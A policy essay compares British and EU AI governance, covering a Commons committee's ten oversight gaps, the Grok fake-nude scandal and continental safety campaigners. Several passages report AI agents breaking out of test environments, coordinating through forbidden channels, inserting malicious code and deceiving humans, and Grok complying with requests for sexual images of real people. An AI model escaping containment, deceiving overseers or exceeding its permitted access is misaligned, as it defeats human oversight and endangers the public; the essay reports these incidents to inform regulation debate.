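The government has been slower to answer the human rights report, to which it was due to reply by 14 November. It had not done so by 1 December, when ten campaigners and academics complained to Burnham in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). They suggested that the delay might reflect a habit of overlooking human rights. The delay alone is weak evidence of that, because governments often miss these deadlines and Burnham had taken office only in July.

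### The ten gaps in "Guardrails for growth"

By the time the human rights report came out, much of the argument in Westminster was about AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human involvement. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described several incidents from the summer in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a statement to Parliament on 7 September. One agent had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. Hundreds of agents in another case had coordinated for several days through channels they were not meant to have.

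The Commons business committee, which had spent part of the year on AI and jobs, began hearings on AI safety on 13 October. Its MPs questioned people who had left jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns, then representatives of four large AI companies, then the AI Security Institute and officials. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee's Labour chair, Liam Byrne, spoke of whistleblowers' warnings about "catastrophic risks". Five weeks later the committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the first of a planned series.

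The MPs present safety as a condition of economic growth. They cite estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, and argue that businesses and the public will not adopt AI that they distrust. They put cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control first among the dangers, a list close to the Bletchley agenda. They also worry about open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are hard to control after release, and particularly about those from China.

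The committee found ten gaps in British oversight of frontier AI. The right-hand column below gives an example of a problem each gap leaves unaddressed.

| Gap | What can happen as a result |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm and risk | Each company decides how much danger is tolerable |
| No legal power to obtain access to models | A company can refuse to let government scientists test its model |
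| No independent verification of safety claims | The public has to trust the company's own results |
| Too little control over training, containment and in-house use | Staff can run a dangerous model for months before its release |
| No duty to produce safety evidence before release | A company can launch a model without showing that it is safe |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Ministers may never learn that an agent escaped its test environment |
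| No power to restrict or halt deployment | A model can stay on sale after officials conclude that it is dangerous |
| Too few safeguards for irreversible release | A company can publish a model that it cannot later recall |
| Inadequate liability and redress | A victim may find nobody to sue |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | An employee who reveals a danger may lose their job |

The gap on in-house use matters because, according to Narayan's statement, all the summer's incidents happened in testing or development environments. A law that applied only at product launch would have come too late for them. Liability is also unsettled. James Arnott, a partner at the law firm Pinsent Masons, told Breese that under English law it appears an AI agent cannot be liable for fraud, for example. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that responsibility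 must lie with the developers and deployers, because only they could have changed the outcome.

The MPs doubted that any single remedy would be enough and said that five "may be necessary" together: targeted laws against known risks, a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm, and international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety. They asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together.

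The duty to prevent harm and the digital rights have consecutive short chapters. The duty applies to the developer before anything has gone wrong and does not depend on a victim coming forward. Digital rights would give individuals protections and remedies. If an AI system wrongly rejects a disabled job applicant, a duty on the developer might have led it to find the fault in testing, but the applicant also needs a way to challenge the decision. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, a right to compensation cannot help the people the weapon kills, so protecting them depends almost entirely on prevention.

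Like the human rights committee, the business committee saw no conflict between the two concerns, but it gave them unequal attention. Its report devotes about fourteen pages to the ten gaps and about two to digital rights, and only one of the gaps, on liability and redress, is mainly about what an injured person can do. Read alone, the business committee's report would suggest that British politicians worry most about frontier risk, whereas the human rights report would suggest the opposite.

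### Whether Britain should legislate at all

More than two years after Labour promised a law on the most powerful AI models, it had not introduced a bill. In autumn 2026 ministers gave several reasons for waiting.

In his September statement, the minister, Narayan, argued that Britain could manage with better practice. He said that existing security measures, along with comprehensive monitoring, "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". He offered £115 million for AI biosecurity and for a team to respond to incidents involving agents, together with official guidance and a cyber security bill, but no frontier AI law. The business committee looked at the same kind of incident and concluded that voluntary cooperation was not enough. They disagree mainly about whether companies will follow good practice when nobody compels them. The incidents weaken the minister's case, because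 some of the world's leading developers had not applied the measures he described, and neither had the government's own AI Security Institute, which was responsible for one of the incidents.

Officials also argued that a British law would achieve little. In September the government rejected an emergency "kill switch" for dangerous AI because blocking a model in Britain would not help much if it remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report.

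At the Labour Party conference later that month, Narayan claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He reasoned that the country lacks the electricity and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

Lawyers who spoke to Breese disagreed. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Training a model on copyrighted material without a licence can infringe copyright, but it usually leads to a civil lawsuit from the owner, not a criminal prosecution. A developer can also buy licences or use its own material. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing knew of no leading British case on the question. The closest is Getty Images' lawsuit against the image-generator company Stability AI. Getty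 dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, and the High Court rejected another claim because the model did not store copies of Getty's pictures.

That case shows a bigger flaw in Narayan's argument. Even if copyright law stopped companies from training frontier models in Britain, it would not stop them from training a superintelligent system in California and selling access to it in London. Sobel's bill would, at least on paper, because it covers deployment and operation as well as development. The shortage of computing power is not a ban either, and the government is trying to end it. Narayan told the conference that he wanted to expand Britain's data centre capacity by the end of the decade so that the country could have some AI capability of its own.

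Two weeks later, Narayan was more open to legislation. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech on 12 October, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but added that the government would not rely on law alone. His model was the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little until the state employed inspectors to enforce them. This history supports building expert institutions, but it is a poor argument for having them without a law, because the inspectors had one to enforce. Narayan also treated AI risk as more than a matter of catastrophe, beginning his list of achievements with action on social harms, including a ban on using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent, before turning to frontier AI.

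Burnham went further in describing the danger when he appeared on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs who question the prime minister. He quoted a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. He proposed four principles: human control at every level, transparency that includes rapid incident reports, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. A transcript appears in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Byrne, who had questioned him, welcomed the principles as an echo of his own committee's report. Burnham attributed them to the institute's letter and to conversations with AI companies and other leaders in preparation for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. If he was right, the committee anticipated the government's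 position more than it caused it.

The prime minister took up themes from the business committee's report within a fortnight, while the human rights report was still unanswered after eleven weeks. None of his four principles mentions discrimination or privacy. Both points support the milder form of the contrast, in which British ministers talk more about catastrophe than about rights, even though Parliament debates both.

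The principles are not law, and on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out making them law for now. He said that it is "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He opposed a legal requirement for independent testing of frontier models before release, and feared that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it acted alone (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). Officials also worry that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created. Days earlier, the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become normal.

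Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Others have argued that clear rules would help the industry. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) records a Lords debate in which one peer said that earlier regulation of telecommunications had helped British business.

Reynolds's fear is reasonable for a country that depends on foreign models, and the business committee concedes that most of the leading developers are outside British jurisdiction. The EU has already imposed legal duties on these developers, so their response there is a partial test of how likely they are to withdraw. But the risk of losing access is a weak argument against most of what the human rights committee wants. Requiring a British benefits office to explain its automated decisions, for example, would give an American company little reason to withhold a model. Apart from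 the planned law on police facial recognition, ministers have not offered legislation of that kind either, so greater concern about one kind of harm than the other cannot explain their reluctance to pass AI laws.

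## The Grok image scandal in British and EU law

British ministers put off a general AI law in 2026, but they repeatedly tightened the law on using AI to make fake sexual images. Much of the pressure came from a scandal over Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that also runs inside his social network, X. British and EU authorities faced the same images from the same company in the same weeks, so their responses are easier to compare than a British summit and an EU statute.

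### The images and X's response

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and tell it in a few words to undress them. Users did this to women and children. Some pictures put children in sexual positions or showed them suffering physical harm, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). This went on for weeks, Ziady reported for CNN.

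Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, an unofficial figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Ofcom (2026), the British regulator for communications and online safety, was more careful about the legal category and said only that the sexualised images of children "may amount to" child sexual abuse material.

Grok had weak safeguards. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, although Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. Claimants in a lawsuit against xAI also allege that the company left out standard industry guardrails.

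By 15 January X had told Ofcom that it had put measures in place. It promised to stop Grok from "undressing" real people, but only in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). A month later Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, said "we won that battle in relation to Grok", as Daily Sabah's *UK targets AI chatbots in crackdown after Grok outcry* reports. His claim was too generous, because Reuters found Grok still producing sexualised images of people even when users said that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

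### What Ofcom could investigate

Ofcom acted under an existing law, the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires social networks to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent this, and remove such content quickly once they know about it. They must also keep children away from pornography. The duties on illegal content had applied since March 2025. Ofcom wrote to X on 5 January 2026, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

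Ofcom judges whether a company's systems were good enough and does not rule on individual posts. It is asking, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service. If X broke the law, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it.

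The Act had a large gap, though, because Parliament had written it for social networks, search engines and pornography sites. Suppose a man asks the Grok account on X to undress a colleague in a photograph. If the picture appears on X, X's duties apply. If he uses the separate Grok app instead and keeps the picture on his phone, the duties on illegal content do not apply to xAI, because no other user has seen it and Grok did not search the internet to make it. If he then posts it on Instagram, those duties apply to Instagram's owner but still not to xAI.

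On 3 February Ofcom acknowledged that for this reason it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service. It could only consider whether xAI checked users' ages properly, since the Act does cover services that publish pornography. Ofcom had already used this narrower power against a nudification site, which uses AI to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. It fined the site for lacking robust age checks, not for producing the images.

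Ofcom's investigation of X has moved slowly. In February and March its researchers tested X and Grok using their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. They found that some unverified accounts could reach age-gated pornography, a problem that had little to do with Grok, and X fixed it. On 14 October Ofcom dropped that part of the case without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as open. Before it can fine X, Ofcom must issue a provisional notice and let the company respond. It has not yet issued that notice.

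### New British offences

Criminal law moved faster than the regulator's case. Sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent, including a fake one, was already illegal in Britain. On 6 February 2026 it also became a crime to create such a fake or ask for one. A man who makes a fake intimate image of a colleague without her consent now commits an offence even if he never shows it to anyone. Parliament had passed this offence in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which also loosened the rules on automated decisions, but ministers had not brought it into force before the scandal.

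Ministers then turned to nudification apps, which they had already promised to ban after two select committees raised concerns, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer a tool that can generate fake intimate images. *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), by the law firm Kingsley Napley, gave 29 June as the date the Act would take effect.

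The Act also requires platforms to take down intimate images within 48 hours of a report, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*, and to stop people from uploading them again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Individuals as well as companies can be criminally liable for failing to comply, according to *Online Safety* by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

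It is less clear whether the tool offence covers Grok. A dedicated nudification app has one purpose, but a general image generator can remove clothing or any other object from a photograph. Burton reported this doubt in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes* when ministers were still planning the ban. The factsheet refers to a tool that "can generate" such images, which is broad enough to include Grok, but the word "nudification" suggests that ministers had simpler apps in mind.

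Starmer promised on 16 February to close the chatbot gap by applying the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content to every chatbot provider. Reports disagree on whether this is already law. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) presented the duty as part of the April Act. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, expected ministers to use new powers to amend the Online Safety Act through secondary legislation, which is detailed rules made by ministers under an existing law. MLex likewise wrote that chatbots were "set to be" covered. The law firm's account is more precise, and by its account the gap stays open until ministers make those rules.

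### The EU's case against X

The European Commission opened its own case under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 26 January, two weeks after Ofcom. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal content and gender-based violence. The AI Act uses the phrase differently, for dangers from the most capable models.

The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out two main questions about Grok. The first is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform. The second is whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before introducing features that could critically change those risks. Ofcom is asking a similar question about updated risk assessments. The Commission also widened a case open since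 December 2023 to examine the system that recommends posts to X's users.

X's annual risk reports under the DSA give the Commission considerable evidence against the company. Vergnolle read the three published so far and found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X's service or a system related to it, although X might argue that it is a separate product.

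The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which concerns scam advertisements. In early December the Grok case was still unresolved. The Commission had fined X €120 million in a separate case about transparency rules, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the American government is joining Musk's attempt to overturn the fine. Vergnolle worries that American pressure could weaken DSA enforcement more generally. If the Commission cannot act over sexual images of children, the most clearly illegal content, it will find it harder to act over disinformation or addictive design.

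The Information Commissioner's Office also opened an investigation of both X and xAI under data protection law on 3 February. It is examining whether they used personal data lawfully in developing and running Grok, and whether they built in enough protection against harmful images. Unlike Ofcom's case, it covers xAI directly, because data protection law applies whether or not users share images with each other. Most of that law came from the EU, so the inquiry is weak evidence of a distinctively British approach. In France, prosecutors suspected by March that Musk had encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites.

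### A new ban in the AI Act

The EU also amended its AI Act, which already prohibited a short list of practices, such as social scoring. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57 for a package of amendments that added another. From 2 December nobody may sell, deploy or use an AI system in the EU that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

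This ban extends to general image tools. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), providers may not put an AI system on the EU market unless it has adequate safeguards against producing such material, such as a way of detecting abuse. The provider of a tool like Grok therefore cannot defend itself by pointing out that most users edit ordinary pictures. The ban also applies whether or not users share the results, so it covers the separate Grok app that Ofcom could not investigate. The Commission is consulting on guidelines about how the ban applies and will accept comments until 8 January 2027.

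National authorities and the Commission's AI Office will enforce the ban, and people can complain to them or go to court. On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission asked Google's and Apple's app stores, Google Search and Meta how they were preventing the spread of nudification apps, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

Nine of the ten most popular sites were still online that afternoon, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. One afternoon is too soon to call the ban a failure, but the companies had known since June that it was coming.

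### Was Britain stricter?

| | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Formal case against X | 12 January 2026 | 26 January 2026 |
| Maximum fine in that case | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Result by early December | No findings | No decision |
| Creating a fake intimate image | A crime from 6 February | AI Act ban on using AI for it from 2 December |
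| Making or supplying a nudification tool | A crime under an Act of 29 April | AI Act ban from 2 December |
| Penalty for the tool | Criminal prosecution | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Britain was quicker, and stricter on most of these points. For a platform with worldwide revenue of €2 billion, all of it qualifying, the maximum fine would be €200 million in Britain and €120 million under the DSA. Britain also made creating such an image a crime ten months before the AI Act's ban applied. Part of this difference arises because criminal law in the EU belongs mainly to the member states, so a citizen of France or Spain may have protection that does not appear in the table.

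The EU is stricter about the design of general-purpose tools. It has told every provider to build in safeguards, while Britain has a criminal offence whose scope is uncertain and a promise to extend the Online Safety Act to more chatbots. The EU's rules are now probably more demanding for the owner of a general chatbot that people use privately.

Neither Britain nor the EU has yet punished X over Grok, though both can impose large fines. Both opened cases within a month of the scandal and were still investigating more than ten months later. Ofcom had warned that such investigations typically take months, and a company as rich as X will probably challenge any hasty decision in court. X did change Grok in January because of political pressure and the threat of penalties.

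### The reasons each side gave

The Commission and British ministers both spoke mainly about protecting women and children, so the contrast between European concern for fundamental rights and a different British concern does not hold here. Starmer said that his government was closing loopholes "that put children at risk". Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* notes that tackling violence against women and girls was one of the government's two stated aims for the Crime and Policing Act. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called fake nudes "a form of gender-based violence". The Commission's January announcement mentioned illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to physical and mental well-being, although the DSA lists fundamental rights as a separate risk category.

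British and EU officials talked mostly about harm and violence, perhaps because voters understand those terms more easily, and less about dignity and privacy. Ofcom did call the images "demeaning" and included privacy among the duties it was examining. It also warned that blocking a whole site could affect freedom of expression, a right that counts against strict enforcement. The EU's Charter protects dignity, privacy and the rights of the child, so a lawyer could describe the whole scandal in terms of rights.

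### Does online safety law count as AI policy?

Someone who believes the split is real can object that this case is about content, not AI. The Online Safety Act and the DSA would treat a fake nude made by hand in Photoshop in much the same way. A government can be strict about such pictures and still see AI itself mainly as a source of catastrophic risk. On this view, the similarity between Britain and the EU is unsurprising, because they already had similar online safety laws before Grok could edit photographs.

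The objection works well against the first stage of the response. Ofcom's case depends on what appeared on X, and Ofcom could not investigate the separate Grok service, which shows how little the Act had to do with AI as such. The objection is much weaker against the later measures. The tool offence applies to whoever makes or supplies the software, the planned chatbot rules would apply even to a picture that nobody has shared, and the EU put its ban in the AI Act itself. Virkkunen justified that ban by saying "removing content after the harm is done" was not enough. Narayan likewise treated the British ban as part of AI policy in the October speech.

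Grok's failure is also relevant to catastrophic risk. Its developer had released a general-purpose model that complied with requests it should have refused. A model that gives instructions for a biological weapon would fail in the same way, with far worse consequences. In both cases, the state has to decide whether to require safeguards before release or punish people afterwards. For sexual images, the EU now requires such safeguards, and Britain has moved from punishing people who share the images towards punishing those who supply the tools.

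How much the case counts against the contrast depends on what "AI policy" means. If the term covers only the dangers of frontier models, fake nudes are irrelevant, but so is most of the evidence that the EU cares about rights, such as its concern with biased recruitment software and wrongful benefit decisions. If the term includes what AI systems do to individuals, the case refutes the strongest version of the claim, that Britain ignores rights, because Britain has binding law on at least one such harm and adopted much of it before the EU did. The case is weaker evidence against the mildest version, because British ministers rarely present these laws as a matter of rights, and they can punish the makers of fake nudes while still talking about loss of control when they describe the future of AI.

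## Continental politicians and campaigners who warn of catastrophe

The Grok scandal was about harm to individuals, so it does not show whether anyone on the continent fears losing control of AI. Several politicians who wrote the EU AI Act did, and said so in writing before Britain announced its summit.

### Twelve MEPs ask for a summit

On 17 April 2023, in *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*, twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) asked von der Leyen and President Joe Biden to convene a global summit on "very powerful" AI. Sunak did not announce the Bletchley summit until June. The MEPs, who did not mention Britain, wanted governments to agree on preliminary principles for developing, controlling and deploying such systems, and EU and American officials to draw up an agenda at their next joint meeting on trade and technology.

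The Commission had designed the AI Act around particular uses, but a model like the one behind ChatGPT can serve almost any use. The MEPs therefore promised to add rules for foundation models, the large models that other products run on. They also asked companies to keep control of the AI they were building, and asked undemocratic countries to show restraint.

The MEPs were responding to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, that called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI. They agreed with the letter that the subject needed political attention, but they did not endorse the pause and disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". They worried about "the gap between the development of AI and our ability to steer it", which is close to a fear of losing control, but they never mentioned extinction, and their warning was milder than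 Sunak's that autumn.

The signatories' roles are more revealing than the letter's wording. Dragoş Tudorache and Benifei were the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, and the other ten handled it for their party groups or for other committees. They came from five groups, from the Greens to the national conservatives. Inquirer News' *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023) reported that all twelve were working on EU legislation on the technology.

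The MEPs got most of what they asked for, but it is hard to show that their letter was the reason. The final Act includes rules for foundation models, after a fight with several national governments. The summit was held in Britain, and Sunak, who had been talking to the heads of three AI companies, had more obvious reasons for holding it than the MEPs' letter.

Rights campaigners also lobbied Tudorache and Benifei. In Amnesty International's *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023), an open letter sent the day before the October negotiations, a group of organisations urged them to defend the Parliament's position on AI in policing, migration and national security. Benifei presented the Act that autumn as a rights-based answer to Bletchley and signed a call for worldwide limits on dangerous AI two years later, so he, at least, did not treat the two as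 rival causes.

### Von der Leyen and Virkkunen

In September 2023, von der Leyen (2023) gave the Parliament a blunter warning in *2023 State of the Union Address*. She read out a statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, had published the statement in May with the signatures of hundreds of researchers and executives.

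She quoted the extinction statement in the middle of a passage about rights. Just before it, she called Europe "the global pioneer of citizen's rights in the digital world", added that the same should be true for AI, and listed the benefits AI could bring to health care, productivity and the climate. After it, she warned of "a narrowing window of opportunity" to guide the technology.

Her remedies were much less dramatic. She wanted "guardrails", by which she mainly meant the AI Act. She also proposed a global panel of scientists on the risks and benefits of AI, modelled on the IPCC, which advises governments on climate change, and offered start-ups access to European supercomputers. Of these measures, only the Act could have restrained a company building a dangerous system, and its rules for the most capable models were still in dispute. She may well have used the quotation partly to make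 the Act sound urgent. But Sunak also combined talk of catastrophe with reluctance to regulate in his speech the following month, so this mismatch was not unique to Brussels.

Von der Leyen later put more emphasis on growth. She announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment, mainly to speed up AI adoption and make Europe one of the leading continents in AI, according to *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, a newsletter from the French safety group CeSIA. In the autumn of 2026, after a summer of incidents with AI agents, she and her commissioners had still not decided whether to tighten regulation. They feared that doing so would hurt Europe economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow, according to a New York Times article summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

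Her ally Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who had signed the 2023 letter, thought this too slow. He complained that her latest State of the Union speech was not ambitious enough on digital matters, and that the Commission's working methods did not suit a technology that changed so fast. He was also dissatisfied with how the Commission was enforcing the AI Act's rules against losing control of models.

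Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, has recently been more explicit than von der Leyen. At a conference that autumn, she mentioned AI agents that had escaped their environments, inserted malicious code and deceived humans. She promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American opposition. The EU also backed a Finnish and Norwegian proposal for an international monitoring body. Virkkunen argued that good regulation creates the trust that innovation depends on, and the Commons business committee made much the same argument in November.

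### A safety centre in Paris

In the spring of 2024, CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, grew out of EffiSciences, a group that trained students in the field. Its founders set out a first-year budget of $338,000 on the crowdfunding site Manifund, with $212,000 for salaries, $74,000 for programmes and $52,000 for general expenses. They had raised $150,000 of this. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, CeSIA had eight employees and three freelancers.

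CeSIA's named funders include Effektiv Spenden in Germany, Longview Philanthropy in Britain, the Survival and Flourishing Fund in the United States and a new Swedish foundation. The EU's Erasmus+ programme paid for some of the training camps that CeSIA's founders had started. Most of these funders are based outside France, but they aren't all British or American. CeSIA's list gives no amounts, so it is unclear which country's donors give the most.

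CeSIA began mainly with teaching and research. It runs accredited courses at two leading French universities and has studied safeguards meant to catch attempts to trick a language model into misbehaving. Every safeguard it tested did badly on at least one set of attacks, with detection rates falling below 34.2%.

By 2026 CeSIA wanted binding rules. Its paper *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006* (2026) compares AI companies with banks before the financial crisis. The banks used their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed. Supervisors could read the books but could not order changes, and credit rating agencies took fees from the firms whose products they rated. CeSIA sees the same faults in the oversight of AI. It wants precise risk thresholds, evaluations that do not depend on the companies' goodwill, disclosure required by law, and international coordination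 so that a cautious company does not lose out to its rivals. British MPs listed several of the same problems among their ten gaps.

CeSIA's influence is harder to establish, because most of the evidence comes from CeSIA itself. It counts 11 citations of its work in the final report of an expert consultation for the Paris summit, and it contributed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It also advised the French government on setting up a national body to evaluate AI.

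That body, INESIA, opened on 31 January 2025. It brings together four existing public institutions, including LNE, the national testing laboratory (LNE, 2025). LNE had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, so the French state had its own expertise, and CeSIA may only have encouraged something that would have happened anyway. CeSIA does have respectable partners. It has run a joint consultation with the Paris Peace Forum on the misuse of AI in cyberspace, in line with the aims of France's 2026 G7 presidency.

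### The call for red lines

CeSIA reached its widest audience with the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It organised the call with The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments, and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the call at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. The launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reported that more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed. More than 300 people and 90 organisations have now signed.

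The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce those limits. The organisers give examples of such red lines but do not insist on any particular one. The right-hand column below shows how each example would usually be classed in the contrast between risk and rights.

| Example of a red line | Usual concern |
|---|---|
| AI must not decide to launch nuclear weapons | Catastrophic risk |
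| Nobody may release uncontrolled agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | Catastrophic risk |
| Weapons must not kill without meaningful human control | Both |
| AI must not manipulate whole populations through superhuman persuasion | Both |
| No social scoring or mass surveillance | Rights |
| AI must not pose as a human | Rights |
| AI must not generate sexual images of children | Rights |

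A broad list probably attracts more signatures, so the mixture may be partly tactical. People from both camps have signed. Signatories include the former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta, the head of Reporters Without Borders, and Mary Robinson, a former Irish president and UN human rights commissioner. Benifei signed, as did Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green MEP who had also signed the 2023 letter. So did Connected by Data, one of the British groups behind the open letter that called Bletchley a missed opportunity.

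Governments had reached no such agreement by early December 2026, weeks before the deadline. A list of eminent names shows that a worry is respectable, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act. CeSIA complained that even Macron's Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety that November, was too weak. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the declaration set no shared limits on risk and that neither the United States nor China signed it.

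### Germany and Brussels

According to the ELLIS Institute's *Coefficient Giving*, the American funder of that name, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $1 million to Maksym Andriushchenko, a researcher at the institute in Tübingen, Germany. His group studies the safety of autonomous AI agents and seeks rigorous ways to evaluate the risks and capabilities of frontier models. The grant funds research, not lobbying, so any influence on policy will probably come through better tests.

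In Brussels the work is more political. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, also publishes the newsletter in which Uuk reported Virkkunen's and Voss's remarks. The institute says more than 60,000 professionals use its resources on the AI Act every week. If that is right, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks has become a standard reference on a European law, which gives it an audience among officials, though they may not agree with it.

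The Foundation for European Progressive Studies, the European social democrats' think tank in Brussels, also signed the Red Lines call. Like other parties' foundations, it gets much of its money from the European Parliament, so it can't plausibly be called an outpost of American philanthropy.

### The sceptics

France has prominent sceptics too. In March 2024 the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, a group of experts appointed by the government, said that people should not be afraid of AI, because "today's AI will not lead to the end of humanity", but that they must be vigilant, as with any tool.

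The commission compared AI with railways and electricity. The speed of trains did not blind passengers, as people had once feared, but accidents were real and governments had to respond to them. The commission saw AI's risks similarly and grouped them into errors and bias, malicious use, and effects on society as a whole. It noted that no system could outdo humans at every task and that language models did not seem to make biological weapons easier to produce than an online search did. It also estimated that AI could add between €250 billion and €420 billion to French GDP within ten years, so it thought excessive caution would be expensive. It concluded that existential threats were hypothetical and could not be "the alpha and omega" of AI policy.

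Much of this argument depended on when it was made. The claim about weapons relied on a RAND study of models that are now long out of date. The railway comparison assumes that people can learn from accidents, which those who fear extinction doubt. The commission was also careless in describing its opponents. It said 60 experts had signed the extinction warning, but its footnote cites a different document, the Future of Life Institute's letter about a pause.

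Yann LeCun, the French computer scientist who shared a Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, sat on the commission while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Bengio and Hinton signed the Red Lines call, but LeCun has argued for years that fears of extinction are misplaced. In his view, language models lack the understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan that a dangerous machine would need. He also argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines.

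In the incidents of summer 2026, agents found a way out of an isolated test environment, which weakens the claim about planning. People could also lose control of an agent that does not want power, if breaking out helps it finish its task. LeCun's confidence in engineering has held up better, because ordinary security measures would probably have prevented those incidents, as Narayan told the British Parliament.

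Members of France's parliamentary technology office took a position similar to the commission's. In a record published by the Assemblée nationale, they cited Marie Curie's maxim that nothing is to be feared, only understood.

The commission nevertheless wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems, so it could anticipate new dangers. The sceptics had therefore asked for much the same kind of institution as CeSIA had. INESIA opened ten months later. In October 2026 Inria, the national computer science institute, announced a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI, according to LaLIST's *Billet : Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026).

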